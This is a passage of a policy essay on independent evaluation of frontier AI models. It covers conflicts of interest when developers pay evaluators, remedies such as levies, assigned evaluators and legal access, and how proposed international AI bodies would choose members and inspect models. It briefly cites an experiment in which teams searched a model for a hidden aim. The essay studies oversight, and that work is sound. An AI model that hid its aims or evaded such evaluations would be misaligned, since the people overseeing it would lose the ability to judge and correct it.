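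Apollo's terms on redaction are fairly good. OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts limit what readers can conclude. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, may talk only to certain staff, and aren't tasked with checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

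OpenAI and Anthropic still choose who evaluates them. OpenAI has little need for the power to dismiss an evaluator, because its engagements are short and it can decline to arrange another. METR and Transluce may each do a second assessment, which gives OpenAI some influence over them even if it never mentions that possibility. Goodfire could have had closer ties to OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

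One proposed safeguard for trade secrets could make evaluators more dependent on the developers they assess. Reuters reports that the companies discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The rule would make leaks less likely, but an evaluator limited to one client has more to lose from offending it.

Amodei moved closer to a legal solution in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He proposed that the law require testing and auditing by a government agency or by outsiders it had authorised (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Under his proposal, authorities could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed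 an unacceptable risk. The law would also require embedded evaluators with near-employee access.

That would remove a developer's freedom to refuse, which is the largest weakness of the September promises. It would not by itself stop developers from choosing and paying their evaluators. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have followed AI law, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This should reduce bias a little, because a company that might have to pay for an accident has a reason to want an accurate warning.

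### Comparing the remedies

Five remedies address different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it would prevent | What a developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Levy paid into an independent pool | Ending an evaluator's income after a bad report | Refuse access, or lobby for a smaller levy |
| Assignment by a third party | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Offer the evaluator's staff jobs later |
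| Disclosure of money and contract terms | Hiding a conflict from readers | Keep using the influence it has disclosed |
| Waiting period for staff who change sides | Rewarding an evaluator with an immediate job | Make the offer and wait |
| Legal right of access | Punishing an evaluator by withholding models | Dispute how much access is necessary |

Kalkar and colleagues propose combining a levy with the assignment of evaluators. A law would require companies to pay into a fund in advance, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would compete by submitting test plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that met the technical requirements. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or missing qualifications, but couldn't pick the replacement. Payment would depend on following the plan, not on the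 result. Evaluators wouldn't earn more for finding more failures, because that would bias them toward finding failures.

A levy of only 0.1% on the revenue of developers that together earn $50 billion a year would raise $50 million, more than the hypothetical 100-person body's annual budget of $38.9 million. But if one developer earned half the revenue and refused to pay, the body would have only $25 million, less than two-thirds of what it needed. The levy would therefore have to be compulsory, so governments would have to collect it, and the body would depend on them to pass the money on.

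A voluntary fund can give a body some protection from its funder. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta cannot cut off the board's funding overnight, but it decides whether to add money when the trust runs low.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent payment is necessary but not enough. It compares embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who don't depend on a bank's goodwill for their pay and can move from asking questions to giving orders. It tests a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays their pension. The paper proposes a pooled fund and a contract that gives an outside supervisor authority to stop certain actions, such as training a model above a set size. The contract would take effect only after enough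 developers had signed, so that the first to join wouldn't fall behind its rivals.

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to supply evidence and leave decisions to regulators and courts, while Rosenbacke and colleagues want somebody outside the company to have the power to stop it. The more limited role would suit a shared international body better, because few states would let foreign officials halt a domestic company's work. A government can ignore the evidence, but stronger powers don't guarantee action either. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

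Both groups of authors have some stake in their subject. Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations that are involved in AI evaluation and would gain from compulsory testing. *Who Can Say No?* discloses that three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions. Their arguments can still be right, and readers can make allowances because these interests are public.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it would have prevented much of the FrontierMath dispute, but it is a poor substitute for changing who pays because it can make people behave worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to estimate the money in a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers didn't discount the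 advice enough to make up for it.

Waiting periods address conflicts of interest involving future employers. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor's staff to wait before joining a developer they supervised. A shared body could pay staff while they wait, to avoid putting off good applicants. If ten evaluators earning $200,000 left for developers each year and each had to wait six months, keeping them on full pay would cost $1 million a year. American accounting law offers another model. It bars an audit firm from auditing a company if one of the company's senior finance executives worked on its audit for that firm in the past year. This shifts part of the burden from the individual to the firm. Recusal is simpler for people who already have a stake, and Kalkar and colleagues would apply it to any evaluator who owns shares in the company or whose close family does.

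Legal access is the only one of the five that directly solves AISI's problem. The European Union's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, demand access to them and fine a company that refuses. American states have started more cautiously. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits by auditors who are financially independent of them. The law doesn't name an authority to approve the auditors, which probably leaves developers free to choose their own. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators earn an official designation but doesn't require any company to use them.

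Even with a right of access, an evaluator and a company may disagree about what the evaluator needs. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator record its requests before testing and that the company be allowed to suggest alternatives. An independent arbitrator would then make a binding decision. If the information still didn't arrive, the evaluator could report that it had insufficient evidence, so a company could not pass by withholding information. A national evaluator could use such a right soon after its parliament created it, but a shared body would need each developer's home state to extend the right to foreign staff, which would be much harder to get.

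Of these remedies, pooled payment and legal access most need to be combined. A developer can still refuse to let a securely funded evaluator test its systems, and an evaluator with a legal right to test them still has a reason to be lenient if the developer is paying it.

### What developers' staff could do

Developers can fairly reply that their own staff know things no outsider does, such as what went into the training data, which tools bring out a model's best performance, and which strange results are probably software bugs. Evaluators who exclude them could seriously underestimate a dangerous model. The hidden-aim experiment supports this point, since the team with the least access failed.

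Rivals have some of this knowledge too, and in August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published evaluations of each other's public models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models were at least as well aligned as its own, while two others showed some worrying behaviour. OpenAI reported both strengths and weaknesses in Claude. The results don't look like an attempt to damage a competitor. But each company had agreed to the exercise and knew the other would publish too, which could encourage restraint as easily as honesty. A company's staff would have a direct interest in a finding that could delay a rival's launch.

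A shared body could use developers' staff without asking them to judge any models. They could repair testing software, teach evaluators how to run large models, and help design methods using older models that are not awaiting release. When their employer's model was under test, they could explain how it worked, help evaluators get its best performance, and check a draft report for factual errors. Other people would choose the tests, set the pass marks, score the answers and decide what to publish. The body should record what the staff advised, since even technical help can influence a test.

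AI company employees also need to be able to speak freely to evaluators. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. This guards against publishing gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over which of its employees' statements can serve as evidence. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. A contract could reduce that fear by listing what staff may discuss and protecting them from punishment when they do.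 Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have the supervisor keep the names of internal critics confidential.

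## How do the main proposals choose their members?

Supporters of a shared AI body have written much more about what it should monitor than about who should belong to it. Five proposals give enough detail on membership to compare, and they differ sharply. For example, China would help found one of the bodies but would probably not be a member of another.

### Five proposals

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four institutions that governments could build separately or combine. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and might monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to the technology. An AI Safety Project would bring together researchers, computing power and models, much as CERN does for particle physics.

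*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes one design in more detail, an International AI Organization that would certify governments instead of companies. A country would pass if its laws met an international minimum standard and its regulator could enforce them. The idea comes partly from civil aviation, where a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), audits national regulators and publishes how far each one complies.

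*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the national institutes. The institutes would test models at home and share data and methods through the Network, while governments agreed safety standards at AI summits. The agency would later check compliance, first remotely and finally by inspecting data centres. Belfield expects this to take a long time. The IAEA, for comparison, took about 13 years from its founding to settle its model inspection agreement.

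*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop companies building AI much smarter than people. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ as an example of where licensing might begin, so the treaty would ban runs that their scheme might allow with a licence.

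The newest proposal is the October 2026 letter from about 400 scientists in 34 countries. The body they want would keep the incident registry and set containment standards for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. According to Report, they argued that voluntary industry commitments were not enough.

No proposal from the middle powers has a text detailed enough to include here. As of December 2026, Britain's Manchester Compact had no text, and the 22 leaders behind the Call for Control had left membership to later negotiations.

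### Who may join, and who decides?

The draft treaty has the clearest rules. Any state could join, and Scher and colleagues hope that nearly all would, but an Executive Council would run it. Its first members would be the United States and China. The council would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the director-general of a technical body for four years. It would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the director-general could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council could admit more members, and it could also invite other states to join its discussions and see sensitive information without giving them a vote.

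Trager and colleagues would let any state seek certification, though they think a small group of states might have to start the scheme. They want a board that includes frontier AI states, other states, technical experts and civil society. Powerful countries could get extra influence through weighted votes, permanent seats or a consensus rule, which tends to favour them in practice. One option is to copy the IAEA, which reserves board seats for whichever states are most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. Countries could then gain or lose seats as their AI industries advanced or fell behind.

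Belfield mainly asks who would be likely to join. Including China could stop states from undercutting each other on safety, but he sees three obstacles: general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese objections to American controls on chip exports, and fears of Chinese espionage. He concludes that an agency of US allies without China is more likely. He gives no voting rules for the agency.

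Ho and colleagues propose four bodies whose membership varies with their tasks. The Commission would have geographically broad governing bodies and working groups made up mostly of scientists. The Governance Organization might begin with the frontier AI states or with a group of aligned ones. The American and British governments, AI developers and civil society groups would probably lead the Safety Project, which might restrict membership to protect the models. The Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes.

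For the scientists' body, Report gave no rules on membership or voting.

### Who does the work, and who pays for it?

Under the certification plan, national regulators would oversee the companies in their own countries, and either the company or a third party would evaluate each new model. The international organisation would send its own monitors into a company only if that company's government asked. This service is meant for states that can't afford a capable regulator. Trager and colleagues suggest that the governing body could elect staff for limited terms, with regional quotas. Quotas would help candidates from underrepresented regions get jobs, but they wouldn't ensure that anyone on the staff could test a frontier model.

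Aviation has a precedent for lending experts. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. An AI body could organise similar help without paying for all of it.

Belfield would leave evaluation to the national institutes and encourage them to specialise. One institute might study the inner workings of models while another tests whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. The Network divided its joint tests in much the same way. The drawback of both arrangements is that each evaluator still works for a government with its own interests.

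The AI Safety Project would recruit leading researchers and get models through agreements with developers. Ho and colleagues thought that researchers could develop tests using only the online access that developers sell to customers. That assumption looks weaker now, because when four teams searched a model for a hidden aim in 2025, only the team limited to customer access failed to find it.

Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese inspectors monitor training runs on site, supported by the technical body's staff. Only council members would pay assessed contributions, on a scale the council would set. Kenya would owe nothing towards the regular budget and have no vote on it. At first, two governments would have to agree how to split the whole bill. If they split it equally, either could halve the budget by withholding its share, and the UN's trouble with its two largest payers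 suggests this could well happen.

The other proposals are much vaguer about money. Ho and colleagues would pool contributions from member states and development programmes for the Collaborative, but they set no scale of payments for any of their four institutions. Trager and colleagues describe their organisation's structure but give no budget rule. Belfield gives none either, although governments would presumably go on funding their own institutes. The report mentioned no source of money for the scientists' body. Fortune (2024) reported that an earlier letter, which Hinton and Bengio also backed, proposed global AI safety and verification funds, with money from governments, philanthropists and corporations, to sponsor independent research.

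### What would outsiders lose?

The certification plan relies on trade restrictions for enforcement. Certified states could refuse to import goods made using AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country advanced chips. Similarly, American aviation authorities can already ban a country's airlines from the United States if the country's safety oversight falls below ICAO standards.

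Barrett doubted that trade threats like these would be credible in a climate treaty. Trager and colleagues address that kind of doubt by making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A government that wanted to spare an ally would then have to change its own law and risk losing its certificate.

This ban would probably work against a small country. It would be much less effective against the United States, because certified states would have to ban products made using American models, including many that their own companies and hospitals rely on. They would be more likely to drop the rule. Trager and colleagues accept that if a few key markets left, others might follow until the stronger version of the agreement collapsed.

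Belfield would deny advanced chips to states that stayed outside the agency or broke its standards. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain. A stockpile would not help an excluded country for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. Belfield acknowledges that the rule would encourage smuggling and seem unfair to some states. The rule also gives the other members little leverage over the United States, which is itself a supplier.

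The draft treaty goes further and would cut non-parties off from chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence. If a state tried to build it anyway, members could start with diplomacy and sanctions and then move to other ways of disrupting the work. Most countries would find it hard to resist the United States and China acting together, but the threat depends on both having joined.

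Ho and colleagues also consider letting members of the Safety Project jointly own its commercially valuable discoveries or license them cheaply, which would give states a reason to join. Everyone could still read the project's safety findings, including any urgent warnings.

The report described no penalty for staying out of the scientists' body. The European Union may see little need for such a body, because its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said a few days before the letter that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

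### How would they handle conflicts of interest?

Leaving oversight to home regulators protects companies' secrets, but a regulator may want its country's companies to succeed. Hans Blix, when he ran the IAEA, compared its work to inspecting an elevator and said that an inspection notice would be less credible if the building's owner had done the inspection. Trager and colleagues quote him in support of international monitoring, but his point also counts against the part of their plan that leaves oversight of the largest developers to their own governments.

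Certification is supposed to make up for this by checking the regulator. When the Financial Action Task Force audits countries' controls on money laundering, it judges whether they work in practice as well as whether they exist. An AI auditor could likewise notice a regulator that had never refused a licence. But without access to the model or the full test records, the auditor would find it harder to tell whether the regulator had accepted a weak test of a particular model.

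Trager and colleagues worry more about espionage. They suggest copying the IAEA's methods for handling national intelligence, such as non-disclosure agreements, private briefings for the director-general and access limited to a few staff. These rules protect the information but don't stop evaluators from favouring a company from their own country.

Scher and colleagues rely on rivalry between American and Chinese inspectors, who would both have to approve a monitored training run in writing. An American inspector who favored an American project could therefore not approve it alone. But a Chinese inspector could block a harmless American run to help Chinese companies, and the Americans could retaliate. Inspectors would not be allowed to take data or storage devices off the site, which would make theft harder.

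Ho and colleagues want a clear buffer between politicians and the Commission's scientists. For the Safety Project, they suggest dual appointments for researchers at AI companies, so that the companies don't lose their safety staff. They don't explain what such a researcher should do when the project examines a model from her own employer. Five of the paper's eleven authors were working for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. Two of Trager's co-authors worked for Microsoft.

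Belfield sets no conflict-of-interest rules for his agency. The scientists asked for "independent oversight" of frontier models, but their report did not explain how they would guarantee that independence.

### Three evaluators and one American model

Suppose an American company has trained a frontier model but not released it. Three evaluators, one each from Britain, China and Kenya, ask to test it. Assume their governments have joined each body whose rules and likely founders would allow it.

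The AI Safety Project could admit the British evaluator if its agreement with the developer covered unreleased models. It would probably turn the Chinese evaluator away on security grounds, at least at first. The Kenyan could join as an individual expert, or later as membership widened. The developer would decide how much access to grant, and the project's internal reviewers would see the results before the public did.

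Under the certification plan, none of the three would have a right to test the model. The American regulator would supervise the company and could accept a test from a British or Kenyan third party. The international organisation could step in only if the American government asked. The regulator would see the test results, while the Chinese and Kenyan governments would learn only whether American oversight as a whole met the standard.

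Belfield's proposed agency would favour the British evaluator, whose institute already tests unreleased models. China would probably not be a member. Kenya belongs to the Network, but its institute has no published record of running a model in a joint test, so it might receive findings without producing any. Belfield expects institutes to share results with partners at least confidentially, and probably to publish a version with sensitive details removed. But the September 2026 dispute showed that even Britain's access can depend on the US government.

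The draft treaty almost reverses this order. The company would probably have broken the treaty by training the model, since even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times the permitted computing power. If the model were small enough to be legal, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have had to approve its training. The technical body could ask for copies of the model and would share information about the training run with Washington and Beijing. A British or Kenyan evaluator could take part by joining the technical body's staff, but neither government would have its own inspector.

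The report described no right to test models under the scientists' scheme. All three evaluators could eventually read about the model in the public registry, but only if it had been involved in a significant incident. The scientists also want organisations that test models with advanced hacking abilities to meet strict containment standards immediately. These standards would make testing safer, but a small institute in Nairobi would find it harder to pay for suitable premises than AISI would.

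### Everyone, allies, two powers or experts?

One argument for universal membership is that a dangerous model can harm people in any country. Another is that developers could avoid the rules by operating from a state that hasn't joined. A body that included nearly every government would also have a better claim to set standards for all of them, and it could draw on more languages and local knowledge.

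Its critics worry most that states with weaker AI industries might join to learn how the leaders build their models. Trager and colleagues cite scholars who believe something similar happened at the IAEA. Supporters can reply that a government doesn't need to see a model to vote on a standard. All members could approve the rules and receive warnings while a small vetted team did the testing. This answers the worry about secrecy well, but it doesn't make a large assembly any quicker, and it makes most members depend on what the team chooses to tell them.

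A club of like-minded states could start sooner. Its members would share information more freely and be more willing to accept each other's judgement when they couldn't share the evidence. But a club of US allies would have no access to China's unreleased models, and Chinese developers would have no reason to follow its rules. Ho and colleagues add that forming a club may make it harder to recruit other countries later.

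Defenders of a club point out that it can expand and may even help wider negotiations. States outside the club have more reason to compromise on a global deal if the alternative is a working club rather than nothing. This is plausible for countries that want chips or access to the members' markets, but less so for China, which already faces chip controls and would be joining a body whose rules its rivals had written.

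A core of the United States and China would contain most of the frontier developers. Its two-member council could change a rule faster than an assembly could, if both members agreed. Scher and colleagues argue that the two countries together could persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join.

The other states would then have to obey rules they had no vote on, and some might refuse. India rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and built nuclear weapons outside it. Scher and colleagues can reply that the council may grow, and that no country would be safe from a superintelligence built by a neighbour. That danger gives governments a reason to want a treaty, but they may still object to this one. A deeper problem is that the two founders must want the treaty themselves, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will did not exist in 2025. They propose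 building up to the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

Independent experts could work together even when their governments would not. A body could choose them for their skill and appoint them in a personal capacity, as the UN's scientific panel does. Such a body could also report awkward findings without first getting every government to agree.

Such a body could not make a developer hand over a model, and its members could still be influenced by their nationalities, employers and careers. Governments could give the experts access by law, but only in countries that passed such a law, and the countries that matter most would again be the United States and China. The objection is much weaker for a panel that only reviews published evidence, but Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that there was relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI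 to review. They suggested that less formal panels might keep up with the technology better than a large intergovernmental commission.

### Does wider membership weaken inspection?

In 2026 a team at an AI safety hackathon studied arms control to find out whether verification concentrates power. They took 128 agreements from the database of the Alva Myrdal Centre, a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament. They coded each agreement for the authority to inspect, the ability to challenge a finding, and the burden of reporting and compliance.

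Few of the agreements studied had strong verification. Those that gave inspectors more authority usually also placed heavier duties on states, but they did not expand the right to challenge findings as much. Agreements between two parties had more inspection and heavier obligations, while those among many parties had more room for consultation but weaker inspection powers. If an AI body followed this pattern, most members would get a seat and a complaints procedure, while a few states kept control of inspections.

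The pattern is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that adding members weakens inspections. Two rivals with large arsenals have a special reason to count each other's weapons, and they might have wanted strict inspections even if other states had joined. The coding also can't show how often states used a power or whom it affected. The team itself noted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty looks mild by its coded mechanisms but places the burden of inspection mainly on states without nuclear weapons.

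Among individual treaties, too, the number of members doesn't reliably predict the depth of inspection. In the early 1970s, the American and Soviet governments agreed to limit missiles without on-site inspections and relied mostly on satellites. Their 1991 treaty also had few parties, but it led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The bans on biological and chemical weapons both have very wide membership, but only the chemical weapons ban has an inspectorate. Its inspectors can visit the 97 chemical weapons production facilities that states have declared under it.

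The IAEA is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. Nearly every country belongs to the IAEA, and Belfield notes that its inspections can be intrusive, but its most powerful members did not have to accept the same scrutiny. An AI body would need to inspect the most powerful countries first. The chemical weapons ban is a better precedent because it also applies to the great powers, but they had agreed to give up the weapons that inspectors were looking for, and no government has agreed to give up frontier AI.

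Voting rules may explain part of the trade-off. If an inspection needs everyone's consent and each member independently has a 5% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95ⁿ for n members, or about 90% with two members, 60% with ten and 12% with 41. The real chances would not be independent or equal, but the example shows how sharply the chance of approval can fall as a body that requires consensus grows.

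A different voting rule can avoid this. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a surprise "challenge" inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote to stop it. Adding members to that council would hardly weaken the rule. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so even a strong formal power may go unused. An AI body could copy the voting rule and also schedule routine tests, so evaluators would not have to wait for one government to accuse another.

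### The proposals side by side

The table uses the AI Safety Project to represent the four institutions that Ho and colleagues described, because its researchers would work directly with models.

| | AI Safety Project (2023) | International AI Organization (2023) | International AI Agency (2024) | Draft superintelligence treaty (2025) | Scientists' letter (2026), as Report described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
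| Who may join | Probably the US, Britain, developers and civil society first; others later | Any state that meets the standards, perhaps starting with a small group | Probably US allies without China | Any state | No details |
| Who decides | Not specified | A board of frontier states, other states, experts and civil society | Not specified | A council of the US and China, by consensus; it may add members | No details |
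| Who supplies evaluators | The project recruits experts, some with posts at AI companies | Home regulators, companies and third parties; international monitors on request | National institutes | The US and China send inspectors; the technical body adds staff | No details |
| Who pays | No contribution scale | No budget rule in the design | No budget rule for the agency | Council members only, through assessed contributions | No details |
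| What non-members lose | Shared ownership or cheap licences for useful discoveries | Export markets and advanced chips | Advanced chips | Chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence | No details |
| How it handles conflicts of interest | Internal review; no rule for researchers with two employers | Audits of national regulators and a mixed board | Not specified | Each rival can veto the other's training runs | "Independent oversight", without details |
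| Who could test the unreleased US model | Probably the British evaluator, if the developer agrees | Nobody by right; the US regulator may accept outsiders | Probably the British evaluator, with US cooperation | The technical body, if the model is small enough to be legal | No right to test described |
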